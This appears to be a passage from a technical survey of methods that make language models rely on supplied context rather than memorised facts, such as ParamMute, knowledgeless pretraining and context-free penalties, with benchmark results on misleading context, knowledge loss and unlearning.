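*ParamMute* combines the margin loss described earlier with a change to the network itself. Each layer of a language model includes a feed-forward network, and earlier research had identified these networks as the main stores of factual knowledge. Huang and colleagues chose which ones to mute as follows:

1. They divided LLaMA3-8B's answers into those that agreed with the document and those that contradicted it.
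2. For each layer, they measured what share of the feed-forward neurons was active during each group of answers.
3. They selected the eight layers in which activity was highest for the contradictory answers relative to the others.
4. They multiplied the activations in those layers by a factor λ, which was 0 in the main experiments. (This λ is a volume control, not the weight of a penalty.)

They then fine-tuned the muted model with the usual loss and the margin loss. In larger models and another model family, the layers with the biggest differences were again late in the network, typically 60% to 85% of the way through.

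Muting and training had largely overlapping effects. On questions where a correct document contradicted the model's memory, muting alone raised agreement with the document by about five points, to 68.6%, and cut agreement with memory to 6.3%. Training alone gave 69.5% and 7.0%, and combining the two gave 69.5% and 6.2%. Muting eight randomly chosen layers and then training gave 67.7% and 7.2%, slightly worse than training alone.

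Huang and colleagues examined 50 of the full model's wrong answers and found that it had still answered from memory in 11. When they asked those 11 questions five more times, the model repeated the same wrong answer every time for eight of them.

### Accuracy without context after muting

The muted model became much worse at tasks without supporting documents. Huang and colleagues compared it with a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), GPQA (difficult science questions) and CoQA (conversational questions). They trained *ParamMute* with λ = 0 and varied λ during testing. Scores are percentages.

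| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | CoQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.1 | 29.2 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| ParamMute, λ = 0 | 9.9 | 27.9 | 45.6 | 27.8 |
| ParamMute, λ = 0.5 | 54.4 | 28.8 | 52.3 | 45.2 |
| ParamMute, λ = 1 | 63.7 | 30.6 | 57.5 | 50.6 |

Most of the drop at λ = 0 came from GSM8K, which mainly tests arithmetic and reasoning. The GPQA score fell by only 1.3 points, though it had little room to fall because guessing among four options scores 25%. Huang and colleagues took the drop as a sign that muting suppresses parametric knowledge, but the results show more clearly that muting harms reasoning.

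The last row is relevant to context-free penalties because the margin loss includes log P(a | q). With muting switched off, the weights trained on that loss scored 2.5 points higher than those from ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that the penalty caused no broad damage. But none of the three tests measures whether the model can still recall the answers whose probability the penalty had lowered. The eight layers were also inactive throughout training, so applying the same penalty to the whole network might have done more harm.

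### Keeping facts in a database

The remaining methods try to stop the model from storing facts at all during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues moved facts into a database. Their models are also called Limited Memory Language Models (LMLMs).

A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, much larger than the models being trained, first annotated the Wikipedia training text. Before a fact such as Napoleon's birthplace, it inserted a database query and the value returned, "Ajaccio". The pretraining loss excludes the returned value, so these models learn to write the query and continue the text using the result, but are not trained to predict "Ajaccio" from memory.

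This is gentler than a context-free penalty because the loss never directly lowers the fact's probability, but the aim is still to keep closed-book recall low.

The table gives results for models with 382 million parameters. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports, and T-REx tests how well a model completes factual statements.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
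|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| LMLM with database | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| LMLM without database | 12.8 | 38.5 |

The database more than doubled the FactScore. Without it, the LMLM still completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements, about three quarters of the ordinary model's score. Apparently the LMLM had still learned some facts in its weights, perhaps from passages where the annotations missed them, or it could guess them from the wording.

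This approach also lets an operator delete a fact by deleting its database entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a benchmark about 200 invented authors. Removing the entries for 5% of the data made the model forget that data without reducing its performance on other questions. The unlearning method they compared it with did reduce performance on other questions.

### Removing names from the training text

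In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the pretraining text with placeholders. "Barack Obama was born in" becomes something like "PERSON74 was born in". The placeholder stays the same throughout a document but has no fixed meaning across documents, so the model can follow who did what without learning facts about Obama. When someone uses the model, software replaces the names in the question and passage in the same way and restores them in the answer.

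Cohen and colleagues trained each knowledgeless model alongside an ordinary one with the same architecture and amount of text. At 1.7 billion parameters and 2.5 billion training tokens, the ordinary model scored 34.7% on LAMA, a test of factual recall, without context, and the knowledgeless model scored 3.9%. When the questions came with context, the knowledgeless model scored 48.5% and the ordinary model 43.2%.

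The facts seem to be missing from the weights. A question about "PERSON74" doesn't identify anyone, which could by itself produce a low closed-book score, but Cohen and colleagues report the same average, 2.9% across LAMA and SQuAD, for a version of the test that left the names in.

The improvement with context did not depend simply on how much the model had forgotten. The table shows average accuracy for several kinds of pretraining.

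| Pretraining | With context | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 43.1 | 34.1 |
| Half of detected names replaced | 44.5 | 20.9 |
| Three quarters replaced | 47.3 | 9.0 |
| All detected names replaced | 48.1 | 2.9 |
| Random tokens masked | 44.0 | 28.7 |
| Ordinary text, then text with names replaced | 46.8 | 28.5 |

The last two rows have almost the same closed-book accuracy, yet accuracy with context rose by 3.7 points when names were missing from the later text and by only 0.9 when random tokens were masked, so poorer recall alone does not make a model better at using context. The model that began with ordinary text gained about three quarters of the full improvement while keeping more than four fifths of its closed-book accuracy. This is evidence that a model can use context well without losing most of its knowledge.

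The averages with context need some caution. They differ from the individual scores that Cohen and colleagues list elsewhere for the same four benchmarks, which average 50.6 for ordinary text and 55.6 for text with all detected names replaced, although the gap is still five points. They also fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training questions, and their largest pretraining run used 20 billion tokens, very few by current standards.

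The knowledgeless model was also better calibrated on questions with context. After 2.5 billion training tokens, its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.091, compared with 0.128 for the ordinary model. After 20 billion tokens, the knowledgeless model's error was 0.076 and the ordinary model's was 0.104. Cohen and colleagues used the probability of the answer's first token as the model's confidence.

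This improvement may not carry over to a context-free penalty. A knowledgeless model has low confidence in facts it never learned, whereas a penalised model has learned the facts and then been trained to give them low probability. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary model may do better when no good context is available.

### Effects on closed-book answers

In the table below, "switched off" means an operator can restore the model's usual closed-book answers without retraining it or reverting to earlier weights.

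| Method | Where it acts | Effect on closed-book answers | Can it be switched off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free penalty | Training loss | Lowers correct ones on purpose | No |
| DisentQA, one answer | Fine-tuning data | Replaces them with "unanswerable" on purpose | No |
| DisentQA, two answers | Fine-tuning data | Keeps them as a separate answer | No need, since the model gives both answers |
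| Knowledge-aware fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data | Keeps them on purpose | No |
| Context-DPO | Preference training | Does not target them, but may change them as a by-product | No |
| Trust-Align | Preference training | Replaces unsupported answers with refusals on purpose; effect without any documents unclear | No |
| Context-aware decoding | Choice of each token at run time | None | Yes, by setting α to 0 |
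| ParamMute | Eight layers and the training loss | Lowers them on purpose | The muting can, by setting λ to 1; the training cannot |
| Limited Memory Language Models | Pretraining text and loss | Limits them on purpose by not training on the facts | No; disconnecting the database only removes more facts |
| Knowledgeless Language Models | Pretraining text | Removes nearly all of them on purpose | No |

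## What a penalised model does when context is present

Since a model can satisfy a context-free penalty without reading, its behaviour with context present depends on which of at least three strategies it has learned:

- A reader takes its answer from the context, so it has no answer when the context is missing.
- A switcher remembers the answer, withholds it when it detects that the context is missing, and otherwise gives it from memory.
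- A forgetter has lost the fact and has not learned to read, so it gets the question wrong with or without context.

The forgetter does badly on the usual loss, so training should normally move a model away from this strategy. A model can still learn it on questions whose context is hard to use, or if the penalty has too much weight.

### The four-condition test

The table shows what each strategy predicts for the World Cup question after training.

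| Context | Reader | Switcher | Forgetter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not "three" | Not "three" | Not "three" |
| Supporting (Argentina has won three) | "Three" | "Three" | Not "three" |
| Irrelevant (a passage on another subject) | Not "three" | "Three" if it only detects that there is a passage; not "three" if it also checks the subject | Not "three" |
| Conflicting (Argentina has won four) | "Four" | "Three" | Neither, except by luck |

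A low closed-book score doesn't distinguish between a forgetter, a switcher and a reader. Supporting passages identify the forgetter, and irrelevant passages identify a switcher that only checks whether a passage is present. Only a conflicting passage distinguishes a reader from a switcher that also checks the passage's subject.

A real model probably mixes the strategies, and the same conditions give a rough estimate of the proportions. Suppose a model could answer 100 questions from memory before training with the penalty. After training, it answers 90 of them correctly when given supporting passages. When given conflicting passages, it gives the passage's answer to 70 and the remembered answer to 20. The model seems to take its answer from the passage for about 70 questions, answer from memory for about 20, and fail on the other 10.

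The estimate has two weaknesses. A model that reads a false passage and rejects it also gives the remembered answer, so the 20 may include cases where the model rightly rejected the passage. A model that has lost a fact but learned to read the passage gives the same results in all four conditions as any other model that reads it. The estimate also needs a comparison with a model fine-tuned without the penalty, since ordinary fine-tuning can improve reading too. No study seems to have run all four conditions on a text-only model trained with the penalty alone.

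The penalty may also affect reading directly, because memory and reading share parts of the network. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) switched off individual attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) in the small model Gemma-2B. They identified the four heads whose removal most favoured the passage's answer when a single sentence contradicted the model's memory. When a coherent paragraph contradicted it, removing two of those four had the opposite effect. Training that weakens such a head to suppress recall could therefore weaken reading in other cases.

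### Why unrelated contexts are harder to game

A switcher can recognise an empty or blank context with one simple check, but it can recognise an unrelated context only by comparing it with the question. For example, one question might ask about the sport in a tennis photograph, and another about the breed of a dog in a second photograph. Swapping the photographs gives two unrelated pairs made from the same questions and images. If a model scored the image and the question separately and added the scores, the two matching pairs would have the same combined total as the two swapped pairs, so the model could not rate both matching pairs above both swapped pairs.

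That judgement can still be crude. A model that detects a racket and the word "sport" can answer "tennis" without working out what the question means. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched the VQA v2 training data for rules of this kind and found about 1.12 million, roughly 90% of which combined words in the question with objects in the image. The rule for "what", "sport" and a racket gave the correct answer 98% of the time on the training data. It fails on "What sport field is in the background?" when the photograph shows a racket but the field is for soccer.

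Dancette and colleagues then collected 63,298 validation questions on which all the applicable rules gave wrong answers. They trained UpDn on VQA v2 with a context-free penalty that used random images, and its accuracy on these questions rose only from 33.91% to 34.41%. Accuracy on the whole validation set fell by 0.18 points. On VQA-CP v2, the same kind of penalty raised accuracy from 39.74% to 55.37%. The penalty had less to correct in VQA v2 because priors based on the question alone are weaker there, but a model that had learned to read images should still have improved more on questions where simple associations fail.

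### A test set that reverses common answers

The way VQA-CP divides its questions explains much of the difference. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* points out that answers common in the training set are rare in the test set, and the reverse, so a model can do well just by avoiding the common training answers. The study demonstrated this with a method that never uses the image:

1. It sorts the training questions by their opening words, such as "Is there a", into 65 types.
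2. It counts how often each answer is correct for each type.
3. It inverts these frequencies and draws an answer at random from the result.

If "yes" is correct for 90% of the training questions of some type, this method answers "no" about 90% of the time. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, both higher than the best published results at the time. Another simple method trained UpDn normally and then always rejected its top answer.

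The study also tested Zhu and colleagues' form of context-free penalty, which minimises P for questions paired with random images. It used 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training set to measure accuracy on familiar data. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Held-out training data | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
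| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
| UpDn, top answer rejected | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 |
| UpDn with penalty, weight 5 | 59.28 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 |
| UpDn with penalty, weight 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |

At a weight of 12, the penalty raised overall test accuracy by 16.6 points, but accuracy on open-ended questions by only 0.25. Zhu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their accuracy on yes/no questions was 86.5%, only about three points above the score for inverted random answers, and their gain on open-ended questions was under two points.

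The penalty also lowered the score on the held-out questions by 10.5 points. As with Grand and Belinkov's adversary, the loss of useful priors probably explains only part of this drop. The model also seems to have partially forgotten common answers, suppressing them even when questions came with their images.

Researchers had usually missed this drop because they measured accuracy on familiar data by retraining the model on VQA v2. In that rebalanced dataset, "yes" and "no" are about equally common, so the penalty has less to suppress. A model retrained on VQA v2 with a weight of 12 lost only 2.7 points of accuracy.

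Some of the benefit appears to be real. When UpDn was trained and tested only on open-ended questions, a penalty weight of 4 raised test accuracy from 45.96% to 47.95% and lowered held-out accuracy from 59.14% to 56.89%. Random guessing scores almost nothing on these questions, so the two-point gain probably reflects slightly better use of the images. This gain is far smaller than the headline gains on VQA-CP.

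*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) presents a test without an artificial reversal. Models train on ordinary data, and the test separately measures accuracy on answers that are rare for their type of question, such as a colour other than red for a rose. According to the survey *Visual Question Answering* (2023), none of the bias-reduction methods Kervadec and colleagues tried improved accuracy on the rare answers.

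### Gains from looking in the wrong place

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) found the same problem in a different family of methods. HINT and SCR use human annotations, rather than a context-free penalty, to train a model to base its answers on the relevant parts of an image. Both had raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by 8 to 10 points. The researchers repeated the training with annotations that pointed to irrelevant or random regions. Without either method, UpDn scored 40.1%.

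| Regions the model learned to rely on | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn in every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The models trained on irrelevant or random regions also agreed with those trained on relevant ones about 90% of the time on which questions they got right. All of them had lower training accuracy than UpDn, at 70% to 76% compared with 84.0%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods worked by making the model forget the common training answers.

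They tested this explanation with an even simpler method. For 1% of the training examples, they kept the image and added a loss that pushed the score of every answer, including the correct one, towards zero. Test accuracy on VQA-CP rose by almost nine points, to 48.9%. A gain of this size therefore doesn't require comparing questions with and without their images, or reading the images better. On VQA v2, where the common answers are the same in training and testing, the method lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 62.6%.

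The human annotations had some effect. Models trained on relevant regions based their correct answers on one of the three most relevant regions more often than models trained on irrelevant or random regions did. But they did so for only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR.

Reich and Schultz (2024) defend this kind of training in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*. Models such as UpDn receive a list of detected objects instead of the raw image, and the detector often misses or misidentifies the important one. In their experiments on GQA, a dataset with detailed object annotations, only 30% of the training questions came with every object needed to answer them. They added the missing objects during training and tested only on questions for which the detector had found all the necessary objects.

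Under these conditions, with uncommon answers in the test set, a newer method called VisFIS raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8%. With the ordinary training data and the full test set, it gained only 0.9 points. HINT and SCR improved by less than two points even under the better conditions. So training a model to use the right evidence can help, but only if that evidence is present. The same should apply to a context-free penalty. If the "supporting" context lacks the answer, the usual loss rewards guessing, and the model can only learn to guess when context is present and not when it is absent.

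### When the context is wrong

A penalty that worked perfectly would produce a reader, and a reader will follow a passage that is false or about something slightly different.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, measured how often current models make this mistake without any special training. Their dataset has 959 multiple-choice questions with five options, one of which is "Insufficient information". Each question comes with three short passages. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, they would be as follows:

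- The correct passage gives the wage for that date.
- The out-of-scope passage truthfully gives the wage for 1 January 2016.
- The false passage gives the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015.

The last two support the same wrong answer. The researchers tested six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and counted only questions that each model had answered correctly without context. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer.

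| Passages supplied | Out-of-scope passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| With the correct passage, average of both orders | 0.9% | 21.0% |
| Correct passage first | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Misleading passage first | 1.4% | 38.1% |

The average for out-of-scope passages partly reflects one model, OLMo-2-13B, which switched 72.8% of the time. The other five averaged 20.6%.

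When the only passage supplied is false, these models already follow it in three quarters of the cases where they could have answered correctly from memory. Penalising correct answers given without context could therefore increase this only within the remaining quarter, where relying on memory currently keeps the models from giving the user a false answer.

Out-of-scope passages differ because a careful reader would notice the wrong year. When Wang and colleagues separately asked the models whether each passage applied to the question, the models recognised only 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages as inapplicable. When they did recognise one, they still chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. A penalty that uses randomly swapped passages is unlikely to teach models to notice the wrong year, because a random passage is nearly always about another subject. Passages about the right state in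 the wrong year would be better training material.

The researchers also told the models to use only applicable passages, and otherwise to choose "Insufficient information". This is roughly the behaviour that a penalty is supposed to produce. With only an out-of-scope passage, wrong answers of the intended kind fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models mostly declined to answer. Although the instruction left the weights unchanged, it also made the models somewhat worse at using good context, with accuracy on the correct passage alone falling from 98.7% to 91.3%.

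The passages in that dataset are single statements. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) uses real web pages averaging 2,347 words. Each of its 920 test cases pairs two pages that give opposite answers to one of 81 yes/no health questions, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss. Experts established the correct answers from scientific evidence. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the eight models.

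| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

The correct answer was "no" in 73.5% of cases, so a model could score fairly well without a page by usually answering "no". The models are also old. Still, an incorrect page lowered every model's score by at least 13 points.

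Llama-3.1-8B also did worse with a correct page than with none. In 15.3% of cases, it answered correctly without the page but wrongly with it. Relying too much on memory cannot explain those errors, because the model had answered correctly from memory. A context-free penalty would have made that correct answer less likely without making a long web page any easier to follow.

Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on medical text, was better than Llama at both using correct pages and resisting incorrect ones. An incorrect page misled it on 31.9% of the cases it had answered correctly without one, compared with 58.7% for Llama. Zhang and colleagues did not train any of the models, so they cannot say which part of Meditron's training helped. But the comparison shows that a model can make better use of correct context without being misled more often by incorrect context.

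### Training on four kinds of context

Training a gullible model to resist misleading context can teach it to ignore all context. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a benchmark and a training method, neither of which penalises correct answers given without context. The benchmark, MIST, has 1,000 questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and workplace policy. Each question appears in four versions: without added context, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint and with irrelevant text. The hints take forms such as a search result, a lecture note or a supposed answer key.

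Recent commercial models were also vulnerable to misleading hints. GPT-5.5 answered 96.0% of the questions correctly without context and 86.1% with misleading hints. When the hint looked like a retrieved document, the model changed 25.5% of its originally correct answers.

The training method, SCOPE, works as follows:

1. It finds training questions that a model answers correctly without context but gets wrong with a misleading hint.
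2. It pairs a correct response with the wrong response that the hint produced.
3. It places the same pair under all four kinds of context.
4. It trains the model with standard DPO to prefer the correct response, giving each kind of context equal weight.

The table compares this with DPO on the misleading versions alone. The last column is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong with a misleading hint. All figures are percentages.

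| Model and training | No context | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
| Misleading-only DPO | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 19.1 |
| SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 31.5 |
| Misleading-only DPO | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 23.3 |
| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 20.6 |

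The danger of training only on misleading hints is clearest in Llama, whose accuracy with correct hints fell by 22 points after this training, to well below its accuracy with no context. A test that used only misleading hints would have counted the training as a success. SCOPE resisted misleading hints about as well without that loss of accuracy.

SCOPE's objective has a gap similar to the one in the context-free penalty. The preferred response is the same in all four conditions, so a model could satisfy the loss by ignoring its context and solving every problem unaided. Judging by the results, this mostly didn't happen. Correct hints raised Llama's accuracy by 9.0 points before training and 8.0 points after it, and Qwen's by 3.6 and 3.1. But Sun and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

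SCOPE also conflicts with the context-free penalty, because it makes the correct answer more likely when the context is missing or irrelevant, while the penalty makes it less likely. SCOPE's target for misleading context is also wrong for users who want to know what a document says.

Without changing the weights, Jin and colleagues try to serve both these users and those who want the truth. At each step, their method compares the model's ordinary prediction with one that follows the context and one made from memory:

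new probability ∝ ordinary probability · (context probability / memory probability)^s

The exponent s tends to be positive when the user asks for the document's answer and negative when the user asks for the truth. On questions with misleading documents, the method improved factual accuracy by up to 65.4 percentage points. But the method relies on the model having a usable answer in memory, so if a context-free penalty has made the correct answer unlikely without context, a negative s steers the model away from it.

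## Loss of general knowledge

A context-free penalty can cost a model more than the answers it targets. Three kinds of loss need separate measurements:

- Penalised facts are the answers that the penalty pushes down, such as "three" for Argentina's World Cup wins.
- Related facts appear in no penalised example but depend on some of the same weights. Grand and Belinkov's adversary may have caused harm of this kind when its model failed on a question that depended on mustard being yellow.
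- Skills such as reasoning can suffer because they draw on recall. To say whether Argentina has won more World Cups than Uruguay, a model has to remember two totals before it can compare them.

No study seems to have measured all three in a text-only language model trained with the penalty alone. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning with documents, which never penalises correct answers, and from unlearning, which penalises answers but supplies no documents.

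### How one training step reaches other facts

Suppose the penalty is log P(a | q). If g is its gradient, and h is the gradient of log P(b | r) for the answer b to some other question r, one step has roughly this effect on the other answer:

change in log P(b | r) ≈ −η · λ · (g · h)

Here η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The product g · h is found by multiplying the two slopes for each model weight and adding up the results. It is close to zero if the two answers depend on different weights. It is positive if the same changes to the weights would make both answers more likely, in which case penalising one answer also makes the other less likely.

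The last layer of a language model gives a simple example. It computes an answer's logit as the dot product of a vector representing the question and a vector belonging to the answer. Suppose the penalty changes only the vector for "three" and lowers its logit on the World Cup question by 1. "Three" is also the number of European Championships Germany has won and the number of sides of a triangle. If the similarity to the World Cup question is 0.8 for the European Championship question and 0.2 for the triangle question, the logit of "three" falls by 0.8 on the first and 0.2 on the second. A probability of 0.70 for "three" on the European Championship question would then fall to 0.51, while a probability of 0.99 on the triangle question would hardly change. Real updates also alter earlier layers, which changes how the model represents the questions and makes the effects harder to predict.

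The penalty also lowers the probability of the correct answer to the World Cup question when the passage is present, but the usual loss raises it again. No term in the combined loss does this for the answer about Germany's titles.

### Fine-tuning with relevant documents

Closed-book accuracy can fall even without a penalty. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, fine-tuned five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about law, health, economics and psychology. Eight one-sentence documents, written by another language model, preceded each training question. None, four or all eight of them were relevant and supported the correct answer. The rest came from a different subject, such as health for a law question.

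The researchers then tested the models on new questions from the same subjects. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five models.

| Documents in the test | Before fine-tuning | Trained with 0 relevant | Trained with 4 relevant | Trained with 8 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting the correct answer | 77.6 | 73.6 | 84.0 | 84.1 |
| None | 46.9 | 49.2 | 47.1 | 44.7 |
| Supporting a wrong answer | 29.8 | 36.3 | 21.9 | 20.2 |

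Training on eight relevant documents rather than irrelevant ones raised accuracy with supporting documents by about 10 points. It lowered accuracy by 4.5 points without documents and by 16 points with misleading ones. The gain was largest for the smallest model (26 points) and was only 3.5 points for the largest model.

Four relevant documents gave almost all the benefit. Going from four to eight raised accuracy by 0.1 points with supporting documents and lowered it by 2.4 points without any. With four, closed-book accuracy stayed about the same as before fine-tuning, so on average these models learned to use documents better with no net loss of recall.

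A model that always saw eight documents in training might do badly without them just because the prompt format is unfamiliar. To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues also gave the models eight irrelevant documents, so that the prompt matched the training format exactly.

| Model | Before fine-tuning, no documents | 0 relevant, no documents | 8 relevant, no documents | 0 relevant, irrelevant documents | 8 relevant, irrelevant documents |
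|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 23.4 | 28.6 | 23.2 | 29.1 | 23.1 |
| 1.7B | 39.7 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 42.3 | 37.2 |
| 4B | 50.0 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 54.9 | 48.7 |
| 8B | 57.9 | 57.6 | 55.9 | 59.1 | 55.4 |
| 14B | 63.5 | 64.7 | 58.4 | 65.7 | 58.2 |

When the prompt contained irrelevant documents, models trained with eight relevant documents still scored 3.7 to 7.5 points lower than models trained with none, so the change in prompt format does not explain the drop. The control is weaker evidence that the weights no longer store the knowledge. A model that has learned to rely on documents for its answers would do badly when the documents are irrelevant, even if its weights still stored the answer.

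The first column helps separate knowledge that training removed from knowledge it failed to add. The 14B model fell from 63.5% to 58.4%, so most of its gap is a decline from its starting accuracy. The 0.6B and 4B models finished within a point of where they started. Their gaps arose mainly because training with irrelevant documents improved closed-book accuracy, while training with relevant ones did not.

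Anyone testing a context-free penalty should therefore compare the result with a model fine-tuned on the same documents without the penalty. Ordinary training with context can cause losses of general knowledge, and a comparison with the original model alone can't separate these from any caused by the penalty.

### What the weights need to store

Uzunoglu and colleagues explain their results by arguing that informative context reduces how much the weights have to store. Suppose Argentina's total could be any of eight equally likely numbers. To answer without a passage, a model has to store three bits of information, enough to pick one of eight. If the passage always states the total, the model can answer correctly without storing any of those bits.

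Their general version measures the information that the weights W carry about the task τ:

I(W; τ) = H(τ) − H(τ | W)

I(W; τ) is the difference between H(τ), the uncertainty about the task, and H(τ | W), the uncertainty that remains once the weights are known. The researchers prove that a longer context can never increase the minimum I(W; τ) needed to achieve any permitted level of error, because a model can always ignore the extra text and answer as before.

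The proof shows that a model can manage with less stored knowledge, but not that training will produce such a model. Cohen and colleagues' knowledgeless models, which read well but recall few facts, are an extreme example of what is possible. Uzunoglu and colleagues' evidence that training moves in this direction comes from the gradients. In all 20 combinations of model and subject, fine-tuning with relevant documents reduced the gradients in the feed-forward networks relative to those in the attention layers.

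They also trained three of the models by updating only the attention layers or only the feed-forward networks. With supporting documents, accuracy was 2.2 to 9.0 points higher when only the attention layers were updated than when only the feed-forward networks were. With misleading documents, it was 5.9 to 12.0 points lower. Without documents, it was 1.9 to 2.9 points lower, although only one of the three differences was statistically significant.

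Pretraining produced a similar trade-off. The researchers trained models of up to 750 million parameters on long books, using context windows of different lengths. Accuracy on closed-book multiple-choice questions peaked with a window of about 2,048 tokens and then declined. Length alone did not cause the pattern, at least for predicting text, because the loss of two small models stayed flat when they trained on long windows stitched together from unrelated passages.

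This argument only partly applies to a context-free penalty. A model with no information about Argentina would give each of the eight totals a probability of one in eight. To lower the probability of "three" well below that without also lowering the others, the model has to store the fact that three is correct. Past a certain point, the penalty therefore rewards a model for storing the correct answer while giving it a low probability. A uniform target avoids this because a model can meet it without storing any facts.

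### Instruction tuning with and without context

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found a similar trade-off in instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on requests and good responses. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on about 29,000 examples, once with relevant passages and once without. On 11 datasets that supplied context, training with passages raised average accuracy from 52.9% to 59.2% for Llama 2, from 57.7% to 61.5% for Llama 3.1 and from 60.2% to 66.5% for Qwen 2.5. When the researchers withheld the context, the model trained with passages did worse than the one trained without them.

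*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), an earlier version of the study, suggests that training with passages makes a model gradually forget what it knew. But it compares two fine-tuned models, so some of the gap between them could come from knowledge or habits that the other model gained.

In an experiment in the published version, Lee and colleagues trained some models on false answers with supporting passages and others on false answers alone. The models trained with passages kept more of their original knowledge and memorised less of the false material. This is probably because a passage makes the answer easier to predict, so training makes smaller changes to what the model remembers.

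The gradient of a context-free penalty comes from the question and answer alone, with no passage to soften its effect. This is also true of Lee and colleagues' training without passages, but the penalty lowers the answer's probability instead of raising it. It therefore probably disturbs memory more than ordinary training with context does.

Computing the loss on the passages as well as the responses trains the model to predict the facts in the passages. In the experiments, this preserved closed-book answers better but weakened the use of context. For Llama 3.1, average accuracy with context was 55.9%, compared with 61.5% when the loss covered only the responses.

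Their preferred solution is to keep both models and choose between them based on whether a question comes with context. This averaged 56.7% over nine datasets, with and without context, compared with 55.6% for a single model trained on a mixture. A version that needs fewer resources uses LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay frozen. Switching between adapters scored 54.5%, and one adapter trained on the mixture scored 53.0%.

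An operator could confine a context-free penalty to an adapter in the same way and load the adapter only when a question comes with documents. The model would then answer closed-book questions with its original weights, so those answers would be exactly the same as before the penalty.

This does not protect general knowledge while the adapter is loaded. If a search returns eight irrelevant documents, a rule that checks only whether context is present sends the question to the model that is worse at answering from memory, which is the situation in Uzunoglu and colleagues' control. Questions that need both a document and outside knowledge have the same problem.

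### Collapse and bounded losses

Research on unlearning gives a better idea of what happens when training pushes answers down. Since gradient ascent can reduce a model's output to gibberish, researchers have developed bounded alternatives. One of them, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts DPO to cases where there is a worse answer but no better one. As given in *CALIBURN*, its loss is

−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log [P(a | q) / P_ref(a | q)])

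P_ref is the probability before unlearning. The loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient is that of log P multiplied by 2σ(β · log [P / P_ref]). This multiplier starts at 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent, and it shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. But with β = 0.1 it shrinks as slowly as the push from mDPO's conditional loss, so NPO limits the eventual damage but does little to shrink the early steps.

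The limit is not always enough. Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, used gradient ascent, NPO and two variants with retain sets to push four models of about 12 billion parameters away from endorsing contested political claims, saving each model every ten steps. The useful versions came from the middle of training. Earlier ones often still endorsed the claims, and later ones could avoid doing so mainly by producing repetitive, damaged or empty answers.

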